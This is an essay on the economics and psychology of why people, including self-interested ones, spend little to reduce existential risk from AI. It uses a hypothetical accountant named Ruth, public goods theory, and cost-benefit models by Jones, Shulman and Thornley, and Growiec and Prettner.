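# Why people do little about existential risk from AI even though their own lives are at stake

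## The puzzle: neither selfish nor altruistic

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will kill everyone, or do harm from which humanity never recovers. Some people who take this risk seriously work to reduce it or pay others to, but many do nothing. Ruth, a hypothetical 45-year-old accountant, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within her lifetime. She has never given money to an organisation that works on the problem or raised it with a politician. Nor is she saving her money and effort for other ways of staying alive. She skips her prescribed pills for high blood pressure two or three days a week, though they cost her only a few dollars a month.

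Selfishness doesn't explain Ruth's inaction on AI, because she is among the people who would die. Her neglect of her pills is even odder, because they protect only her.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly they harm each one. A car theft is personal and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and one's own death is personal and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. One of the paper's examples is a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. On Bostrom's scale, a fatal stroke and an AI catastrophe would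 harm a person equally badly, but the catastrophe would also kill many others.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Altruism*, Richard Kraut calls behaviour altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake, and selfish or egoistic when the desire to benefit oneself is the only motive. Real motives are often mixed, so it helps to compare them with simplified cases. A strict egoist is an imagined person who gives weight only to their own welfare and pursues it consistently. They take their pills every day, and rescue a stranger from a river only if they expect to benefit themselves. A strict altruist weighs everyone's welfare equally and is just as consistent, so they would rather cure two strangers' migraines than their own. A partial altruist gives others some weight, but less than themselves. They might give $50 to a flood appeal and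 spend $2,000 on a holiday.

The strict egoist is a standard for comparison, not a theory of human nature. Psychological egoism is such a theory, and it holds that self-interest ultimately motivates everything anyone does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. A psychological egoist will insist that she did it to feel like a hero or to escape reproach. But the theory allows for weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on egoism: people can aim at their own welfare and still fail to act on that aim. Ruth's skipped pills therefore show that she is not a strict egoist, but they do not refute psychological egoism.

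The remaining terms come from economics. A public good, such as a lighthouse, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh treated human survival as a global public good. If one country pays for safer laboratories or better AI safeguards, every country gains, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay.

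The value of a statistical life is what people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. Someone who will pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying has an implied value of $10 million, which is about the figure used in US policy. This measures what small reductions in risk are worth to people, not a price for which anyone would agree to die. The method relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from their choices instead of their words. Choices are a good guide to values only when people understand what they are choosing. If a man says he cannot bear traffic noise but rents a flat on a main road because it is $40 a month cheaper, his choice implies that quiet is worth less than $40 a month to him, unless he viewed the flat on a Sunday and didn't know how loud it gets.

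### The argument

Ruth's behaviour is puzzling because of an argument with four premises.

1. A person's own survival is worth a great deal to that person.
2. The risk that AI will kill them is not negligible.
3. Something within their power would reduce the risk, at a price below what the reduction is worth to them.
4. They know this.

If all four hold, a strict egoist would pay, and a strict altruist would pay more. Let V be the value of one life and Δp the amount by which a payment of c lowers the chance of catastrophe. The egoist pays when Δp × V > c. The altruist counts all N people who would die, about eight billion, and pays when Δp × N × V > c, so the altruist would make any payment the egoist would. Both would first look for a better use of the money. An altruist might find that malaria nets save more lives per dollar, and an egoist might sensibly buy blood-pressure pills first and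 never spend anything on AI. Ruth neither pays to reduce the risk from AI nor looks for a better use of the money.

The extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs and the money that drivers spend on safer cars are evidence about the first premise. They show how much people value another few decades of life. Attitudes to ageing research are better evidence of whether people would value another few centuries. One comment on the LessWrong post *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world* says that humanity in general gives extreme longevity no priority and mostly regards the wish for it as a neurosis of the super-rich. A follower of Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to the person who dies, would reject the first premise.

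Experts and members of the public have forecast the size of the risk. Nobody can check their forecasts against a record of past extinctions, and Bostrom warned that societies cannot learn to handle this risk by trial and error, as they did with car accidents and epidemics. A strict egoist like Ruth also needs a narrower number than most forecasters give, the probability of a catastrophe within her lifetime, because a catastrophe in 2150 would not harm her.

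The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which must say that something *Ruth* can do would reduce the risk enough to be worth it to *her*. The weaker claim that something would reduce the risk may well be true of governments or of humanity as a whole, but it is not enough for the argument. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. This client believes that handing resources to such AI systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about that. But one court case adds very little to the problem, so the client won't pay the extra $9,900 for a human lawyer. Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who weighs only their own share will take more risk than is good for everyone together.

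That resembles overfishing, but *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* points out one difference. A fisher who holds back while the rest of the fleet carries on ends up worse off, even if the fish recover, but someone who prevents extinction without anyone's help still comes out far ahead. The benefit is large enough to justify even a lone contribution, provided it succeeds. Whether it is likely enough to succeed can partly be calculated. Laboratory games in which a group must pay to avoid a shared loss show what people do when their own contribution can decide the outcome.

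Surveys of what people believe about AI and their own influence are relevant to the last premise, as are experiments on how people handle rare events, large numbers and unwelcome news. Yet a person can accept all four premises and still put off acting until next month, which a strict egoist, by definition, never does. Ruth puts off taking her pills in this way. The example includes them to show delay without free-riding, since nobody else can take them for her.

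Three explanations are therefore worth distinguishing. One person's effort may do almost nothing to reduce that person's own risk. People may care about others in ways that don't depend on how much their help achieves. Or they may neglect even the risks that they alone bear and could reduce.

### Early statements of the puzzle

Bostrom identified part of the puzzle in 2002. He noted that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, which markets may undersupply, and he was surprised by how little systematic work anyone had done on the subject. He suggested this was because the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, because the subject was speculative and spread across many disciplines, and perhaps because it was depressing and people preferred not to think about it.

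Michael Anissimov's essay *Immortalist Utilitarianism*, from about 2004, came closer to Ruth's case by starting from self-interest. He valued five ordinary days at 1,000 "utiles", which makes a life of 80 years worth roughly 6 million. He asked whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body at death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. He assumed a 0.1% chance of revival, a 10% chance that a cure for ageing follows, and a life of 10,000 years if both happen. The expected gain is about 74,400 utiles, so the life insurance that pays for the freezing is worth buying if it costs the equivalent of 10,000.

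From there Anissimov moved to ageing research, which might help everybody, and then to existential risk, because extinction would make both useless. He guessed that people put more into life extension than into preventing extinction because they thought the risk, or their own influence on it, was tiny. Perhaps they also expected good publicity for futurist ideas to raise awareness of the risk eventually, or feared being shunned as doomsayers. He also described a "loafer problem", in which everyone expects somebody else to deal with the risk.

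The essay argues for cryonics on grounds that a strict egoist could accept, but its case for spending a million dollars to cut existential risk by 0.0001% depends on quadrillions of future people. Even an egoist who was certain to live 10,000 years if humanity survived would gain only a millionth of that from the million dollars, or less than four days of expected life.

The life-extension movement has faced a similar puzzle that doesn't involve extinction. Fight Aging!'s *Ultimately, Self-Interest Will Emerge as a Driving Force* (2012) complains that the very rich age to death at the same pace as everyone else and could pay for research that might change this, but mostly do not. It still expects self-interest to prevail eventually. A later post, Fight Aging!'s *Perverse Incentives in Age and Funding Longevity Research* (2013), gives a reason to doubt this, which is that the people with the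 most money and the greatest need are old and have the least time to wait for results. Billionaires are a good test of the puzzle because one of them can change a small field alone, so they can't excuse inaction by saying that a single contribution makes no difference, though they can still say that the research may fail.

The LessWrong discussion *existential risk for non consequentialists* began with a post asking how to make the case for reducing existential risk to people who do not judge acts by their consequences. One reader thought egoists would be harder to persuade. Someone replied that the prospect of a very long life might sway them, since existential risks threaten their chance of personal immortality, but admitted that this was a long shot.

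Others were less hopeful. One objected that, to an egoist, the end of the world is not billions of times worse than the death of all their friends and relatives, so a tiny chance of preventing it matters less to them than to a utilitarian. A self-described egoist added that hoping for a very long life would be a reason to care *less* about long-term existential risk and more about getting the long life. Another contributor pointed out that priorities also depend on age, since some people expect to die before a cure for aging arrives and others expect to be in time for it. The promise of immortality therefore raises the stakes for an egoist but doesn't settle whether to focus on reducing existential risk or on living longer.

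*Existential risk as common cause*, a 2018 post by the pseudonymous technicalities, argued that almost any value gives a reason to prevent extinction. Someone who lives for art, for example, should want there to be people to look at it. The post lists "avowed egoists" among those who can ignore the argument, but notes that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler disagrees. It says that people with a person-affecting view, who count only effects on those who exist or will exist regardless, probably have to act if the chance of extinction within one lifetime is as high as perhaps 1%. An egoist facing the same 1% chance would count only their own death, rather than the eight billion deaths counted on the person-affecting view.

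### Whether saving a group that includes oneself is altruism

Suppose Ruth changes her mind and gives $1,000 to a group working on AI safety. By Kraut's definition, the gift is selfish only if she wants nothing except to benefit herself, which is unlikely if she has a family or neighbours she likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts preventing harm to others as altruistic, as well as doing them good. But Ruth also hopes the gift will help keep her alive. *Altruism, Ethical*, an encyclopedia article, warns against classifying every action as either selfish or altruistic, since people often help others partly because they expect something back.

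This became a practical dispute inside effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (2022) argues that preventing extinction does not fit what most people mean by altruism. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had pointed out that telling readers AI might kill them and everyone they know was an easier pitch than appealing to duties to descendants in the year 30,000. Its author, who organised an effective altruism group at Microsoft, admitted to worrying mainly about personal harm and harm to loved ones. On this view, even a completely selfish person has reason to care about existential risk, and most people's indifference is a failure of reasoning rather than morals.

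One commenter replied that the public regards climate activists as altruists even when they expect to suffer from climate change themselves, and sees people who campaign for their own marginalised group the same way. The commenter also made a rough estimate, assuming that the risk from AI this century is 10%, that the whole field of AI safety cuts it by a tenth, and that one researcher contributes a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That researcher then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing catastrophe. This saves 7,000 lives in expectation, which is a fine result for an altruist, but it lowers the researcher's own chance of dying by only one in a million. The commenter put the risk of dying from a Covid vaccination at three times that.

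The inputs to the calculation are guesses, but it also addresses a partly different question from the essay. The essay is about what motivates people, and fear for one's own life clearly can. Another commenter said that it helped motivate some productive researchers. The calculation is about what would justify the effort, and nearly all of the benefit it counts comes from saving other people's lives. Supporters of longevity research are in a similar position. *Is Life Extension Altruistic?* points out that young supporters don't need the treatments yet and old ones may not live to see them, so both are mostly helping other people.

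Another reply was that many people do not decide by this kind of calculation. They use what philosophers and economists call team reasoning, asking "what should we do?" before "what should I do?" They regard doing their part as ordinary good sense rather than as a sacrifice or a calculated choice. For example, someone bailing water out of a shared boat may never have wondered whether they are doing it for themselves or for the others.

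The essay granted that the calculation was a strong argument against asking people to work on existential risk purely out of self-interest, but replied that the public and governments also needed to take the risk seriously. A voter who cares only about staying alive has little reason to donate $500, but may have good reason to support a tax that takes $500 from everyone to reduce the risk, because everyone's money together buys far more safety than one person's donation.

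## What a self-interested society would pay

A $500 tax on everyone is a decision for a whole society, and a few economists and philosophers have tried to work out how large such a tax should be. Their calculations test the argument's first two premises, that people value their own survival highly and that the risk from AI is not negligible. Some of the calculations give no weight to future generations. In effect, these estimate what a country of strict egoists would agree to pay if each could be sure that the others would pay too.

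### The price of a small risk of death

US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that European agencies tend to rely on surveys that ask people what they would pay for a little more safety.

The reduction in risk is usually about 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Officials update the figures for inflation and rising incomes.

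A 1% risk of death is a hundred times as large as a 1-in-10,000 risk, so at the same rate, removing it is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than the average American's share of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), about $85,000. But the $100,000 buys a better chance of living out the rest of one's life, perhaps 40 years, and people can spread the payments over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years, they would pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income.

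### Jones's model

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore built a model in which money buys only some safety. It has one representative person with an income y, who spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. Consumption gives the person satisfaction, or utility, written u(c). At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, the person gets V, the utility of the rest of their life. A factor β, slightly below one, shrinks V because people give later benefits less weight. The person chooses x to maximise

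u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

The person in this model is selfish, since V covers only their own future. But they are also representative, so when they spend x, everyone else does too. The model therefore describes someone choosing a tax that everyone will pay, and Ruth can't use it to decide whether to donate on her own.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If it were worth more, the person would do better by consuming less. Economists call this the first-order condition:

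u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the utility of the last dollar consumed. The right side is how much one more dollar reduces the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving.

Jones then measures the effectiveness of spending by an elasticity, η, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. In symbols, η = −δ′(x)x/δ(x), so −δ′(x) equals ηδ(x)/x. Putting that into the first-order condition and solving for x gives x = ηδ(x)βV/u′(c). The last step is to divide both sides by c. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), and the result is

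s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c).

The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Dividing the utility of remaining life, V, by the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), converts it to dollars, and dividing by annual consumption, c, converts the dollars to years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

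For a rough lower bound, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. This effectiveness is very low, since if everyone spent 1% more, the risk would fall only from 1% to 0.9999%. By the formula, society should spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), so Jones's lower bound is well over $500 billion a year.

To get beyond a lower bound, Jones had to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumed that money can remove only part of the risk and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before:

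δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people paying, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. In Jones's baseline case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger comes after ten years, when a 40-year-old who had 40 years to live has only 30 left, so he lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million.

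With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending is nearly nine times as high as in the rough calculation because effectiveness rises from 0.01 to 0.275, even though the value of life and the risk are both lower here. Multiplying 0.275 by the remaining 0.67% risk and by a remaining life worth about 103 years of current consumption gives 0.19, which corresponds to an s of about 16%.

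Jones varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
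| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

When spending reduces risk more effectively, the best amount to spend can fall as well as rise. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society can buy most of the available safety for 12.5% of GDP and stop there.

Society should sometimes spend nothing on reducing AI risk, because even the first dollar would be worth more as consumption than as safety. In Jones's approximation, this happens when three numbers multiply to less than one: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years before the danger, and the amount society would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, with a 1% risk, these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk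 is 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3, and even a perfectly coordinated society acting selfishly should spend nothing. The same is true if the risk is 1% but only a tenth of it is removable.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with an answer of zero fell to 13%. Each answer is the best one if that run's inputs are known to be true, so the average may differ from the best policy for a society that has to choose without knowing which inputs are true.

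These results come from a working paper of March 2025. The abstract of Jones's published chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) has the same $100,000 figure and the same conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. The period in which the risk might arrive is now "the next decade or two" instead of "the next decade".

### Covid-19 and asteroids

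Jones calculates what a society should pay, and he offers the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that societies do pay on this scale. Americans responded to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3% by cutting back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. If AI is at least that dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't press the comparison, because the pandemic was short and 4% may have been the wrong amount. His earlier calculation with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, implied that society should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

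In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that money spent on preventing extinction protects every country equally. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected anyone else, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

Chevalier therefore looked at asteroids, which can also threaten everyone. By a generous estimate, the US spent $3 billion on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, and she guesses that this halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an impact wiping out the US population by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, this reduction saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times as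 much.

A cheap success doesn't by itself prove that the US is spending too little. That conclusion depends on Chevalier's assumption that further spending would have bought safety at the same price. If extra safety would have cost more, she says, the implied value of life would be higher. If she is right, though, free riding can't fully explain the gap, because her figure compares American spending with American lives only, and the US already pays for most of the world's asteroid defence, so it has few others to rely on. The public isn't against the work either. In a 2023 Pew survey that she cites, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She also suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is adequate.

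### A cost-benefit test

Jones treats society as one payer. Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay even if no other country does, counting only American lives. They consider a ten-year package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, or at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.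 Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets all the benefit ten years later, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans who are alive today.

The package passes the test even on cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

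Of the roughly $320 billion in listed items, around $300 billion is for defence against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI part did nothing. But by the same cautious arithmetic, $10 billion for AI is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by only about 1 in 50,000.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives much larger sums. The term "p(doom)" is popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper models a benevolent planner who can choose between a world where advanced AI brings 30% growth a year but might kill everyone, and one with the same growth and no danger. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever.

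That figure is less extreme than it looks, because consumption in this imagined economy grows so fast that after about seven years the remaining eighth would equal everything people consume today. It is also a poor guide to what selfish people would pay. The planner adds up welfare over an infinite future, discounted by 3% a year, so most of the people who benefit haven't been born. The figure is also the value of removing the risk, whether or not money could remove it.

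Growiec and Prettner's results also depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The 87.5% figure assumes that it does so fairly slowly. Under that assumption, the planner would accept up to a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were to do without the AI and its growth. Under an assumption they consider more realistic, the planner would accept at most 0.28%.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

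People who accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk won't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. At the same rate, removing a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which few people could pay. Jones's model partly allows for this, since each dollar people give up hurts more than the one before. Without that effect, his baseline answer would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%. When he halved the value of a life, the answer was still 8.3%.

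Other official measures put a lower value on life. American health researchers often judge a treatment worthwhile if it costs less than $50,000 for each year of healthy life it adds. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date because inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would more than double it. At $100,000 a year, they value the 0.1-point reduction at $412 billion, barely more than the cost of the package. At $50,000, the reduction would be worth about $206 billion, less than the package costs, although they believe many of the package's parts would still be worth funding.

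In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, slides about Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari, like Chevalier, questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Extinction may be much worse, because it also ends human history. But a strict egoist loses one life either way, so Jones's selfish calculation doesn't depend on the answer.

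The probabilities are a more serious weakness. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that the wording of such questions can affect answers, and quotes a former president of a leading AI society who thought that many of the questions took the pessimists' point of view. Shulman and Thornley admit that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the researchers reworded questions slightly. They reply that the case for spending often requires only that the risk be above some low level. Jones also uses a low figure, 1%, which is well below the survey's median.

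In Jones's baseline model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk over the coming decade is below about a quarter of 1%. Growiec and Prettner report an estimate of 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Such estimates usually cover the whole century, and only part of that risk would fall within the next ten years. So if the superforecasters are right, a selfish society that fits Jones's other assumptions might have no reason to spend anything. But uncertainty about the probability could be a reason to spend more. Lashkari suggests that people may dislike unknown odds, in which case they might plan for the highest probability they find plausible.

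The effectiveness of spending is the least supported number. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year's GDP would remove, and the two main calculations differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of US GDP a year for ten years, or about $3.1 trillion, lowers the risk by roughly 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a $400 billion package to lower it by 0.1 points. That is more than 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar, though their package covers more kinds of disaster. They support their figure with a thought experiment. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 possible worlds that fit what we know about ours.

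It is also unclear what a government would buy with the money. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline safety budget would be some 16 times larger. Many proposals for making AI safer would also restrict how companies develop it, which would slow progress. Jones's model leaves this out because it treats safety as something society can buy separately. Restrictions might make safety cheaper in dollars, but society would give up some of the benefits of AI.

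Reducing existential risk need not be a selfish country's first priority, even if the spending is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules. But they accept that priorities change when future people count for more. They cite estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century and only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People who care only about the living have more reason to worry about the 5% chance of war, so they would spend relatively more on nuclear weapons and less on AI. They would also have little use for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because almost everyone alive today would be outside them. For such projects, Shulman and Thornley suggest spending whatever citizens are willing to give out of concern for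 the future, which would be $1.65 billion a year if each American gave even $5.

Their case for the main package doesn't depend on such generosity, but somebody still has to persuade the government. They concede that self-interest gives few people a reason to do that, because a campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. If Ruth gave up her evenings to campaign for the package and succeeded, she would receive one part in 330 million of the American benefit.

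## What a self-interested individual would pay

Giving money has the same problem as campaigning. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion would lower the risk of human extinction in Ruth's lifetime by 0.1 percentage points.

### What a dollar buys

If every dollar lowers the risk by the same amount, one dollar lowers it by one in a trillion. At $10 million per life, that is worth a thousandth of a cent to Ruth, so a strict egoist would keep the dollar. But the same dollar also makes everyone else slightly safer, and its total benefit to all 340 million Americans is about $3,400.

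Now suppose the government raises the $1 billion through a tax of about $3 a head. Each taxpayer's risk of dying falls by one in a thousand, which is worth $10,000 to them, so an egoist who wouldn't donate $3 should gladly pay the tax.

One donated dollar usually changes nothing, but very occasionally it lets an organisation hire another researcher. Unless Ruth knows that an organisation is just short of what it needs, her best guess at what her dollar will do is still the average effect of a dollar.

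The $1 billion figure is optimistic. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package, which also covers nuclear war and pandemics, could cost up to $400 billion. The table compares the two cases, using the least favourable end of their figures and ignoring the delay before the benefit arrives.

| | $1 billion | $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
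| Value to the donor of giving $1 | 0.001 cents | 0.0000014 cents |
| Value of that $1 to all Americans | $3,400 | $4.70 |
| Tax per American to fund everything | $3 | $1,200 |
| Value to each taxpayer | $10,000 | $5,500 |

At the higher cost, the tax is still worth paying, but the donation is far from worth making. A donation would pay for itself only if the whole one-in-a-thousand reduction cost no more than $10,000. If each further reduction cost the same, $500,000 would remove the entire 5% risk that Ruth fears, and somebody would presumably have paid it by now.

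Working on the problem is no better value for a self-interested person. The researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing catastrophe gets about $10 worth of personal safety from the work. Ruth's pills are much better value. If they cost her $5 a month, or $60 a year, they are worth buying as long as they lower her risk of death by at least six in a million each year. Giving the same $60 to AI safety would lower her risk by six in a hundred billion.

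### Whether it helps to be rich

A billionaire who would pay $50 billion to escape certain death would get five cents' worth of safety from each dollar donated, since a dollar reduces the risk by one in a trillion. Giving more doesn't improve the return. A billionaire who paid for the entire $1 billion programme would get $50 million worth of safety and be $950 million worse off. The $50 billion already allows for how little a dollar matters to someone that rich.

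People may pay a higher rate for small reductions in risk than for escape from certain death. Ordinary Americans do, since their rate of $10 million is more than most of them own. But the billionaire's rate would have to reach $1 trillion for the donation to pay for itself. Alternatively, safety would have to be 20 times cheaper than Shulman and Thornley's figure, at $50 million for the 0.1-point reduction. A very good project might achieve that, and a billionaire who found one would have a selfish reason to fund it. Ruth would need safety to be 100,000 times cheaper.

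### The theory of public goods

Economists worked out the general form of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. J. Daniel Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, traces the part played by Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined a "collective consumption good" as one that many people can consume at once without leaving less for anyone else. Samuelson's later examples were national defence and an outdoor circus, which he contrasted with bread. Only one person can eat a given slice of bread, so its value is what that person would pay for it. Everyone consumes the same national defence, so society should add up what each person would pay for a little more, and keep buying until the total falls to the cost:

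MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

Each MB is the value to one person of an extra unit, and MC is what the unit costs. A strict egoist considers only their own MB. In the $1 billion example, the MC of an extra dollar spent on safety is $1. The MBs for Americans alone add up to $3,400, but Ruth's own MB is a thousandth of a cent.

Samuelson concluded that neither a market nor voluntary payments would reach the right total, because people can hide how much they value a public good. If the government asked Ruth how much she valued safety and billed her accordingly, her best answer would be "nothing". He considered indoctrinating people to answer honestly, but did not expect them to comply. Critics objected that few government services fit his definition of a public good. An extra car on a motorway, for example, slows everyone else down. Survival fits the definition almost perfectly, because Ruth can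 escape extinction without making her neighbours any less safe.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) applied the idea to groups. Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not work for something they would all gain from, even if they agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. Many social scientists had assumed that self-interest would be enough. Olson compared the members to firms in a competitive industry. The firms all want a higher price and could get one if they all produced less, but a single firm that cut its output would lose sales without affecting the price.

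Olson rejected the argument that Ruth should pay because otherwise others will follow her example and everyone will lose. He answered that nobody in a large group notices one missing payment, so it changes nobody else's mind. He pointed to taxation as evidence. No major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and everyone needs law and order.

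The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lays out the reasoning of a person in Ruth's position. If others are producing the good, she will get it without paying, and if they aren't, her payment won't produce it. She is a free rider only in the first case. If hardly anyone is paying for AI safety, she is in the second case, and she keeps her money because it would achieve nothing for her. So if she is strictly egoistic, learning that others are doing less than she thought gives her no reason to start paying.

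The same entry argues that climate change isn't a free rider problem among individuals, because people who are old and rich today would not be better off if they all cut their emissions. They pass most of the harm on to people who are younger or not yet born. But if the danger from AI is close, Ruth and her contemporaries would all gain from a $3 tax, so a politician could in principle sell it to entirely selfish voters.

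People cooperate more than Olson's theory predicts. Elinor Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, observed that many people vote, pay their taxes honestly and give time to voluntary associations. In a typical laboratory version of the problem, a player who puts 10 units into a common fund gives every member of the group, including themselves, 5 units, so a strict egoist would contribute nothing. Real players contribute between 40% and 60% of their money in the first round and less in later rounds. Ostrom's explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who will contribute as long as enough others do too. Unlike strict egoists, they have a reason to stop contributing when they learn that few others are.

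These players got back 50 cents for each dollar they put in, 50,000 times Ruth's return. Their groups were also small enough for contributions to be noticeable. People who contribute when they get back half their money might not do so if they got back almost none of it.

### Why governments also underpay

A tax avoids the problem with donations, but governments also have weak incentives to act. In his Australian Treasury lecture of May 2026, Leigh gives five causes of the gap between the social benefit of preventing extinction and the private benefit to whoever pays for it. Future people can't vote or pay for their own protection. Countries can free-ride on each other. Companies profit from more powerful technology but share the benefits of safeguards with their rivals. Insurers have long records of house fires, which affect about one home in 300 each year, but nobody has a similar record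 from which to estimate the risk of extinction. And politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen.

Of these, a strict egoist's reluctance to donate depends only on the sharing of benefits. The $3,400 figure covers only living Americans, so the gap is very large even if future people don't matter. The gap would be just as large if Ruth knew the exact probability of extinction.

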